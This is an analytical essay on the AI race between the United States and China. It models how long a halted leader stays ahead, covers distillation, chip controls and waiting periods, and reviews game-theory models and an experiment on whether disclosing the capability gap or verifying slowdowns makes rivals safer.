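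Breakout time also needs an end point, and there is none for AI that everyone accepts. According to the Modern War Institute's article, the United States and China would probably not have intelligence good enough to tell when the other had reached superintelligence, or when its models had really begun to improve themselves. People might agree that a system was superintelligent only some time after it appeared. The Soviet test happened on a definite day and left debris that an aircraft could collect, whereas a model that crosses an important threshold inside a data centre leaves no comparable evidence.

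Governments can also track nuclear material much better than the inputs to AI, as Minval Politika's account of the *Foreign Affairs* article notes. Inspectors knew Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% to the nearest 100 grams, though even that figure was out of date soon after they lost access.

An AI lead is in one way easier to judge than a nuclear lead was. Anyone can download the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, whereas no American could examine a Soviet bomb design in 1949. American officials are therefore unlikely to be years wrong about Chinese models already released. A mistake as large as the one about the Soviet bomb would have to involve an unreleased Chinese model or a sudden advance that nobody had predicted.

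Just as a country with enough fissile material still has to build a weapon, a country with the most capable AI model still has to put it to use in its armed forces, laboratories and factories. The Modern War Institute's article cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has found that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy. But each additional bomb needs another 25 kilograms of uranium, while a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Cyberattacks need little besides the model and the chips, so the delay there could be short.

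The nuclear comparison works best for a follower trying to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower then has a fixed target, the leader's current level, and knows that it can be reached, as Soviet scientists did after 1945. It also has whatever it has stored up by then. Analysts would still have to estimate how fast it can cover the remaining distance when the leader is no longer advancing ahead of it.

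## How long a halted leader stays ahead

Qian quotes Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. The rule would be right if Chinese developers kept advancing at the same speed after American developers stopped. Gan works out what happens if part of that speed comes from the American developers.

### The catch-up formula

In Gan's model, a follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed number of points, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap each month, so when the gap is G points, diffusion adds δG points. A follower has more to learn from the leader when it is further behind. The follower's total speed is a + δG points a month.

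When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed. Each small piece of the gap, dG, takes dG / (a + δG) months to close. Adding up the pieces from the original gap down to zero gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The calendar lag is simpler. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, the leader was also moving at a + δG points a month, so it passed the follower's level G / (a + δG) months ago. Let s be the share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion just before the halt. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

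T* / lag = −ln(1 − s) / s

A follower that gets almost none of its progress from diffusion catches up with a halted leader in a time equal to its lag. A follower that gets half of its progress from diffusion takes 1.4 times its lag, and one that gets 80% takes about twice its lag.

In the earlier example, the gap was 12 points, the lag was six months and both sides gained 2 points a month. Suppose about 1.6 of the follower's 2 points came from diffusion and 0.4 from its own research. After the leader halts, the follower slows down as it approaches:

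| Months after the halt | Gap in points | Follower's speed in points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.4 |

After six months, the follower still has almost a third of the gap to close, although we would expect it to have caught up by then based on the lag alone. Closing the rest takes about another six months.

### Where the twelve months come from

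The AI Futures Project estimated a catch-up time of about a year but gave no calculation for it, and nobody has measured it. Gan takes that estimate and the project's figure of 4 to 8 months for the lag as given, and uses the formula to calculate how much of China's progress would have to come from diffusion. The share is 94% with a four-month lag, 80% with a six-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

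The table runs the formula in the other direction, from the share to the catch-up time in months.

| Share of progress from diffusion | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 58% | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| 94% | 12.0 | 18.0 | 23.9 |

Gan also fitted a more realistic version, in which computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research. The share required to match a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up is almost the same in this version, at 81%. This agreement doesn't make the twelve-month figure any more certain, because Gan fitted both versions to it.

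The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a separate estimate based on computing power, as ChinaTalk recounts. The top American developers have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which by past experience should put them about 13 months ahead. The think tank estimates that Chinese developers recover 6.5 of those months through distillation, a way of copying existing models. If American developers halted, Chinese developers would need about 13 months to reach their level without copying, and somewhat less if they could still copy the models that already existed. This puts the catch-up time between 6.5 and 13 months, with a year near the top of the range.

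ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because American companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. The catch-up time grows in proportion to the true lag. With a nine-month lag, a diffusion share of only 50% would be enough to make the catch-up time about a year.

### Slowing down without halting

If the leader keeps advancing at ν points a month, the gap G changes by ν − a − δG points each month and stops changing when it reaches (ν − a)/δ points. If the leader advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research (ν ≥ a), this gap is zero or more and the follower never overtakes the leader. A slower leader eventually loses its lead, unless it reaches its final goal first.

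| Leader's speed in points a month | Where the gap settles | How long the leader could then halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (full speed) | 12 points | 12 months |
| 1.0 | 4.5 points | 6.8 months |
| 0.5 | 0.7 points | 1.6 months |
| 0.2 | Follower overtakes after 16 months | – |

A leader at half speed would lose its lead in a year if the follower did all its own research. In the case considered here, the follower relies partly on the leader's research, so the leader keeps more than a third of its lead indefinitely. At a quarter of its speed, the leader still stays ahead, but it has less than two months to notice a sudden advance by the follower and respond.

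In Gan's more realistic version, the leader normally spends half of its computing power on capability research, and could cut this to about 0.86% without ever losing its lead. The number is so low because, at equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed, and because Gan assumes that four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research. A leader that spent 0.5% on capability research and 25% on safety would lose its lead after about 20 months. Planning around so low a threshold would be reckless, since it depends on the assumed year. If China does more of its own research than Gan's figures imply, the leader has to move faster to stay ahead.

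### How much Chinese developers copy

Distillation is the best-documented form of diffusion. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples generated by its most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but the method also works on a competitor's.

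In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. By September, Anthropic had reported that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages in five months. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an April White House memorandum describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". China rejects the accusation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

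These numbers measure how much the companies collected, not how much they learned. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times, which is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) gives a reason to expect a smaller effect. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, says that copied examples mostly give a model its starting point, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

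Beren also suspects that Chinese companies copy models because copying is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples, and adds that China has plenty of such experts. This is a serious problem for the formula, which treats the follower's own research speed as fixed. If Chinese developers copy to save money, they could make up much of the progress lost after an American halt by spending more. They would then catch up sooner than the formula predicts, even if 80% of their progress today comes from copying.

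ByteDance may provide a test of how much copying matters. *The Imitation Trap*, by AI Under Heaven, says the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. The reported reasons were fear of the White House's reaction and a belief that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. Diffusion works the same way in Gan's model. If ByteDance now falls behind Chinese companies that still distil, copying matters a lot. If it keeps up, a halted American leader has less time than the formula suggests.

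Followers also copy methods and buy the same materials later. The newest datasets and practice tasks for reinforcement learning are expensive, but ChinaTalk notes that their makers often sell them to more companies for much less a few months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that an innovation narrows the gap only if it helps companies with few chips much more than those with many. It adds that copying mainly helps a company catch up, and that a company has a chance to overtake the leader only if it finds better methods faster. Chinese developers have found some better methods, such as DeepSeek's ways of making models cheaper to run, but ChinaTalk thinks American innovations far outnumber them. American companies can also copy the Chinese ones.

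A leader can reduce diffusion without slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be collecting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and companies can buy records of conversations from people with legitimate accounts. When a model works on a customer's computer, the customer also sees every file it edits and every test it runs. Chinese developers can use those actions to train their own models to program, without seeing any hidden reasoning, and programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

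In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion at the moment of the halt lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

American companies could also keep developing models but delay their release. Chinese developers would then have only older models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the delays to preserve or perhaps widen the true American lead. Meanwhile, the lag between released models would shrink, and officials who watched only that lag might conclude that the delays were letting China catch up.

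The formula leaves out the theft of models. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American models' trained parameters, but cites no confirmed case. Going faster does not protect a leader from theft, because it gives the thief a better model to steal. The AI Futures Project argues that a leader that slowed down and used the time to secure its models could have a larger lead once AI surpasses people.

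### Chips

A follower's own research depends on its chips. The follower in Gan's fitted model does only as much research as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would support, and Chinese developers have much more than that. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a ratio of 16 to 1, or about 6%, the same as the Institute for Progress. Gan also calculated catch-up times for followers that do more of their own research but start with the same six-month lag.

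| Follower's own research speed compared with the leader's | Share of the leader's computing power that would buy it | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.7% | 12.0 |
| 27% | 7% | 9.1 |
| 42% | 18% | 7.6 |
| 71% | 50% | 6.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 4.4 |

A ratio of 16 to 1 is close to the second row and suggests a catch-up time of a little over nine months. In Parrack's comparison of one leading company from each country, the American one does research 1.9 times as fast, which falls between the third and fourth rows and suggests about seven months. These figures are rough because they rely on Gan's assumption about how research speed depends on computing power, and because total computing power is a poor guide to how much of it goes into research. But seven to nine months fits the chip estimates better than a year does, and a cautious leader would plan for the shorter time.

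Chinese companies get some of their computing power from American chips. The White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity, that Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases, and that China's lag could grow to nine months if the measures against distillation work too.

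Postponed releases do not show how much Chinese research has slowed. If losing access to chips halved its speed, a twelve-month catch-up time would grow to about 16 months under the simple formula. The rule is only weeks old, so it is too early to see its effect in released models. DeepSeek is also moving its software to Huawei's chips, and the rule cannot stop that move.

### Six weeks that cost two or three days

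Whether a leader is seven or twelve months ahead, its lead shrinks only as fast as it gives up progress. Lifland estimates that Anthropic loses only two or three days' worth of progress from its six-week delay in pretraining.

Because other research continues, the company mainly loses six weeks of help from the next model. If that model would have made research 6% faster, a 42-day delay would set the company back about two and a half days. The company would be moving at about 94% of its normal speed, far above the overtaking threshold. In the example with 2 points a month, it could do this forever and the gap would shrink only from 12 points to about 11.

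A waiting period delays a leader more than a single halt of the same length because it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Lifland gives results for two earlier milestones.

| Wait before a new model may help with capability research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
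|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. The delays add up because each model takes longer to build and is then held back too, so later milestones are delayed by more than the wait itself.

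How much a waiting period slows research depends on how fast models are improving. If better models doubled the speed of research every six months, researchers using models 60 days out of date would work at 79% of full speed. If the doubling took two months, they would work at half speed. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage of waiting periods, since they have the largest effect when progress is fastest and most dangerous. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself also have less reason to object, because if they are right, the rule will slow research only slightly. The project suggested a wait of about nine months.

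Two runs of the same model are not independent evidence. The results may also overstate how effective waiting periods would be, because Lifland applied the wait to every small improvement, while Amodei's proposal covers only much more capable models. A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. The estimate for the pretraining pause may instead understate the slowdown, because it assumes that research continues as before, although Anthropic has moved some of its engineers to safety work. The number of days lost also doesn't measure whether the extra preparation time will make Anthropic's next model safer.

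Limits on computing power slow research much more. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that cutting a company's computing power for research to a tenth would slow the period of rapid AI-driven progress about sixfold, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. A leader moving that slowly could not stay ahead for long if its rival was free to continue and did most of its own research.

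### When to use the lead

Gan's results also raise doubts about slowing down late. In an illustrative scenario, two countries racing at full speed have an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader lets its researchers use only older models, the risk from its own AI falls, but the total risk rises to 87%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower can then nearly catch up while taking no such precautions. If the leader instead limits capability research to 5% of its computing power throughout and uses 25% for safety, the total risk falls to 41%.

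The AI Futures Project thinks time is most useful near the end, because researchers will then have much better models to help with safety work. Both views can be right, since a late slowdown is more useful if the follower also slows down and more dangerous if it doesn't. Gan's ranking also assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the risk is 99% with a full-speed race, 97% with the rule on older models and 86% with the 5% limit.

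A complete halt is also hard to time, because the best moment to start depends on how fast AI would improve, which nobody knows in advance. In Gan's scenario, a leader that halts for the full twelve months and keeps doing safety research cuts the total risk from 80% to 29%, if the danger ends with the first country to finish. The best moment to start is as soon as AI can automate the engineering of AI systems, if it would then take 18 months to surpass human scientists in every field. If it would take 36 months, the leader does better to wait almost 15 months before halting.

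felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues from the same uncertainty against a complete halt. A company that stops too early does its safety work on models that are not yet very informative, and may have no more time later, when it needs it most. felipecalerof would rather have limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more. The AI Futures Project wants to practise with moderate limits immediately, partly because a government that waits for the critical moment may recognise it too late.

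## Whether knowing the size of the gap makes rivals safer

A government could time a slowdown better if it knew how far ahead it was, but rivals also react to what they learn about the gap. A company that discovers it is a year ahead can relax, while one that discovers a competitor right behind it may cut corners to stay in front. Several mathematical models of races compare these reactions, and their results differ on which matters more.

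### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the simplest model in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ. It also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

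A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B has 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, each does best by setting its safety at half that capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6, so A wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% chance of disaster.

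If both capabilities are public, A can no longer be that careful, because B could lower its safety to just under 0.45 and win. A is sure of winning only if it cuts its safety to 0.3. Its score is then 1.2, which B can match only by taking no precautions. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 70%.

Now suppose B's capability is only 0.4. Once A knows this, it can be completely safe and still win, so the chance of disaster falls from 25% to zero. With these values of enmity and µ, disclosure lowers the risk if B has less than half of A's capability and raises it if B has more. The two cases are equally likely, but the average increase in risk is larger than the average decrease, because once the leader is completely safe, a bigger lead can't reduce the risk further.

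The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. In the first row, a team that doesn't know its own capability has an even chance of winning. Lowering its safety by 0.01 would raise that chance by 0.005 and add a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to be less than fully safe.

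The second row shows that disclosure can help when enmity is lower and capability varies less. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, and in this race both teams are often weak. If capabilities are public, the risks teams take depend on the gap between them, and a follower that minds losing less has less reason to undercut a careful leader. With five teams, knowing one another's capabilities makes little difference.

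Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 know far more about their own models, so the practical choice is between the last two columns. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and keeping it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

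### When the better team can lose

The highest score always wins in this race, so even a tiny advantage is worth a large sacrifice of safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but add luck. If the two sides have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and m is the race's decisiveness. A side that is 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time if m is 1, 86% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 20.

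The effect of disclosure depends on how much luck decides the race. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, making capabilities public makes the race safer if m is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above. In the extreme case where the better side always wins, the risk is about 49% under the earlier formulas with or without disclosure, so disclosure does almost no harm.

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. As luck plays a larger part in who wins, cutting corners does less to decide a close race, so both sides quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak states that cut corners because they assume they are behind. These states also become more careful as luck matters more, but more slowly.

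Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high near the end of a race. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the United States put far more money into the project. It later tested the bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By this reasoning, disclosure is more useful early in a race than late. But nobody knows how to measure decisiveness for AI, or how near the end of the race is.

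They also sort four historical cases by the size of the gap and by whether the rivals could see it.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities hidden** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Intercontinental missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| **Capabilities known** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. Argentina and Brazil could have built them too, but they knew how far behind they were and stayed out. The Soviet Union hoped its boasts about missiles would persuade the United States to give up. Instead, the Americans had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this buildup. Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing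 for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they were chosen to fit it. Two of them also overlap. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in the same month as Khrushchev's boast about missiles, and the United States sped up in response to both, so comparing the two cases cannot show whether openness or secrecy made the United States speed up.

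In the races discussed so far, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause one. These seem closer to AI, where several companies train powerful models at once. The risk is higher in these races, whatever the rivals know about each other, because each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

### Followers that gamble

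In these models, close races are the most dangerous when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close one. Both sides in its model always know who is ahead, but each learns more about the technology over time and can either deploy it now or wait until it can do so more safely.

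A simplified version of the follower's choice shows why it might gamble. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 and losing is worth −e, where e is the follower's enmity. Suppose the follower will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys immediately, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing. Waiting is worth −e and deploying is worth −0.2 − 0.5e, so the follower gambles if e is above 0.4. If its chance of winning were only 5%, with the same risk of disaster, it would gamble only if e were above 0.8.

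The most dangerous follower is therefore a hostile one that is far enough behind to expect to lose, but capable enough to have some chance of winning. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, and would have less need to gamble. The leader may also deploy earlier, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower waits, and catching up raises the risk.

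This differs from the first model because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot wait for safer technology. Which model fits better depends on whether AI developers expect to learn how to make their systems safe before a rival wins. Stafford and colleagues also expect that openness can make a gambling follower more cautious by bringing it level with the leader, but can also help a follower that had given up become capable enough to gamble.

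A leader could use its knowledge to make a deal instead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the size of the gap helps determine whether such a pact can work. Negotiators would therefore need a reasonable estimate of the gap before making an offer.

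### Promising to go slower

A rival also wants to know what the other side will do next. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of being first but does not guarantee it. When more companies race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them even if they stayed out.

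In the economists' model, if one company credibly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work. A cautious public AI project could have a similar effect on private companies. The model could also explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in going faster. Common rules would reduce the pressure on all of them.

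This helps a leader that wants to slow down alone, but only if winning depends partly on luck. In Armstrong's race, where the highest score always wins, the effect of a promise depends on who makes it. For example, Teams A and B could again have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, but with an enmity of 0.5.

| | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | A | 0.6 | 40% |
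| B commits itself to a safety of 0.5 | A | 0.8 | 20% |
| A commits itself to a safety of 0.8 | B | 0.5 | 50% |

B's promise helps both teams, because B was going to lose anyway and now loses to a more careful winner. A's promise backfires, because B can overtake it while taking fewer precautions. A leader should therefore promise only as much caution as its lead allows, unless the follower makes a promise too.

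Either way, rivals have to believe the promise. They cannot check Anthropic's training delay or its 14-day wait, so these may not convince them to slow down too.

### An experiment on falling behind

All these results assume that rivals calculate their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company developing a technology. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 of these people.

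In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more that round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, which the players split if they tied.

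Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, which could wipe out everything a winner had earned in the game. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of how willing people were to take risks did not predict their choices. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often.

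They then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that players copied each other. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too in the next round were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest model, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, but only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. In the preregistered analysis, the effects of the opponent's last move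 and of race position both narrowly missed significance.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their central findings are exploratory and do not show what caused the players' choices. The game also left out the danger to others, since a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. Players could always see both positions, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding the gap would have made them more careful. Testing that would require a second group of players who could not see each other's progress.

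### Size, direction and safety effort

The race models suggest separating three facts: how large the gap is, who is ahead, and how much each side spends on safety. Proposals to measure the gap often treat it as a single fact that a company or government either knows or doesn't.

Revealing the size of the gap usually makes rivals safer if the gap is large, but can push them to compete by cutting safety if it is small. Companies could not avoid this by publishing only large gaps, because rivals would soon take silence to mean that the gap was small. Among the leading American companies, public test scores already show that the race is close, so further disclosure may do little extra harm. The gap between the United States and China is larger, and a better estimate of it could make American leaders more willing to slow down.

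Secrecy about the size of the gap has other drawbacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could go to war, each believing it was likely to win. Armstrong's model and its successors cover accidents but not war. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. But openness may not help at every stage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying AI research slows a race during development but makes its final stage less stable.

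The effect of revealing who is ahead depends on who finds out. In the first race, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, one team could secretly learn its rival's capability while the rival carries on as before.

| Who knows the rival's capability | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team | A, the leader | 25% |
| Only A | A | 10% |
| Only B | B | 55% |
| Both teams | A | 70% |

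In this example, the safest arrangement is for an evaluator to tell only the leader how large its lead is. The leader can then use that lead for safety, whereas a follower that learned how close it was could use the knowledge to overtake. This arrangement would be hard to maintain, because the follower would become suspicious when the leader slowed down. The follower would also have little reason to admit evaluators who reported only to its rival.

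Information about safety effort has different effects. Seeing a rival take precautions can make it easier to take them too, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. The experiment suggests that carelessness may spread in the same way. Learning that the leader is spending more on safety could still tempt a determined follower to try to overtake it, because that spending makes the leader easier to pass.

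Sharing safety techniques is different from revealing how much a company spends on them, and it can backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both sides hold back their most capable technology when it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster with each use. If research lowers that chance to just under 17%, both deploy it, and the total risk goes up. At higher levels of enmity, rivals may already be using their riskiest technology, in which case making it safer reduces the danger.

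A company can also reveal its safety effort without revealing the gap. An evaluator could confirm, without publishing a new model's scores, that the company had kept the model out of capability research for 60 days or had moved a certain share of its computing power to safety work. Rivals would know that the company was keeping its promise, but not how close they were to overtaking it.

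## Whether a joint slowdown can survive secret cheating

Evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping a promise only if they can see the work the promise covers. A company that wanted to cheat would use a model or a building that the evaluators did not know about. A joint slowdown can survive secret cheating if the cheater gains little from it, or if rivals find out while they can still respond.

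### Two companies and a moving safety line

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. A disaster can happen only when the more capable company is ahead of safety knowledge. It could then come at any time, and it would end both companies' profits for good.

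A company's profit rises as its own AI improves and falls, by less, as its rival's AI improves. As an invented example of how these effects weigh against the risk, suppose that a company's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 20% a year, a rival's lowers it by 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the risk is the same however far AI is ahead of safety.

| Risk of disaster per year | Stable outcomes | Reason |
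|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing | Racing together adds 5 points a year to each company's profit growth, which outweighs the risk |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing, but a company that slows down alone loses 10 points of growth |
| Above 10% | Only pacing | The risk outweighs even the cost of slowing down alone |

In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival will also slow down once it catches up, the leader does better by waiting for it. But the leader then gives up its whole lead, whereas Amodei wants a joint slowdown that preserves America's lead. The leader waits only if safety is not too far behind. Otherwise it races forever, so companies that put off slowing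 down for too long may lose the chance to do it.

Pacing is easier to sustain if AI is more dangerous, companies care more about future profits, or safety advances faster. In the example, if safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%, because a company would give up less growth by slowing to that speed.

So far, each company can always see how capable the other's AI is. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that progress becomes visible only when a company releases a model, after a fixed delay. A company that breaks the pact can race during that delay without its rival noticing, and it keeps its lead even if the rival then races too. Their formula gives the longest delay that pacing can survive, shown here for the same example with companies discounting future profits at 20% a year.

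| Risk of disaster per year | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 8 months |
| 6% | 17 months |
| 7% | 39 months |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Hidden progress does the most harm when AI is only just dangerous enough to make pacing worthwhile. METR found a model that Anthropic had not released for at least three months after training. In this example, a three-month delay would prevent pacing only if the risk were below about 5.2% a year, though real profits may not match the example's numbers.

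Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. Revealing capabilities made a close race more dangerous in Armstrong's model, but the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see a rival speed up and respond.

The companies in this model care only about profit, and pacing would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. But the model also has them agree on how dangerous AI is, and real companies disagree about this. If one company put the risk at 3% and the other at 8%, the first would see no reason to keep the pact.

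### A pause that gets harder to guard

Gan studies a pact, with inspectors, in which two countries stop improving their AI but continue their safety research, so the capability gap between them stays the same. Both keep installing chips, and in Gan's main example computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower starts cheating, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to reach the leader's frozen level. Catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts two years later.

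This shortens the response window, the time the leader has to discover the cheating and restart before the follower passes it. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a secret programme would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though neither country's AI has changed.

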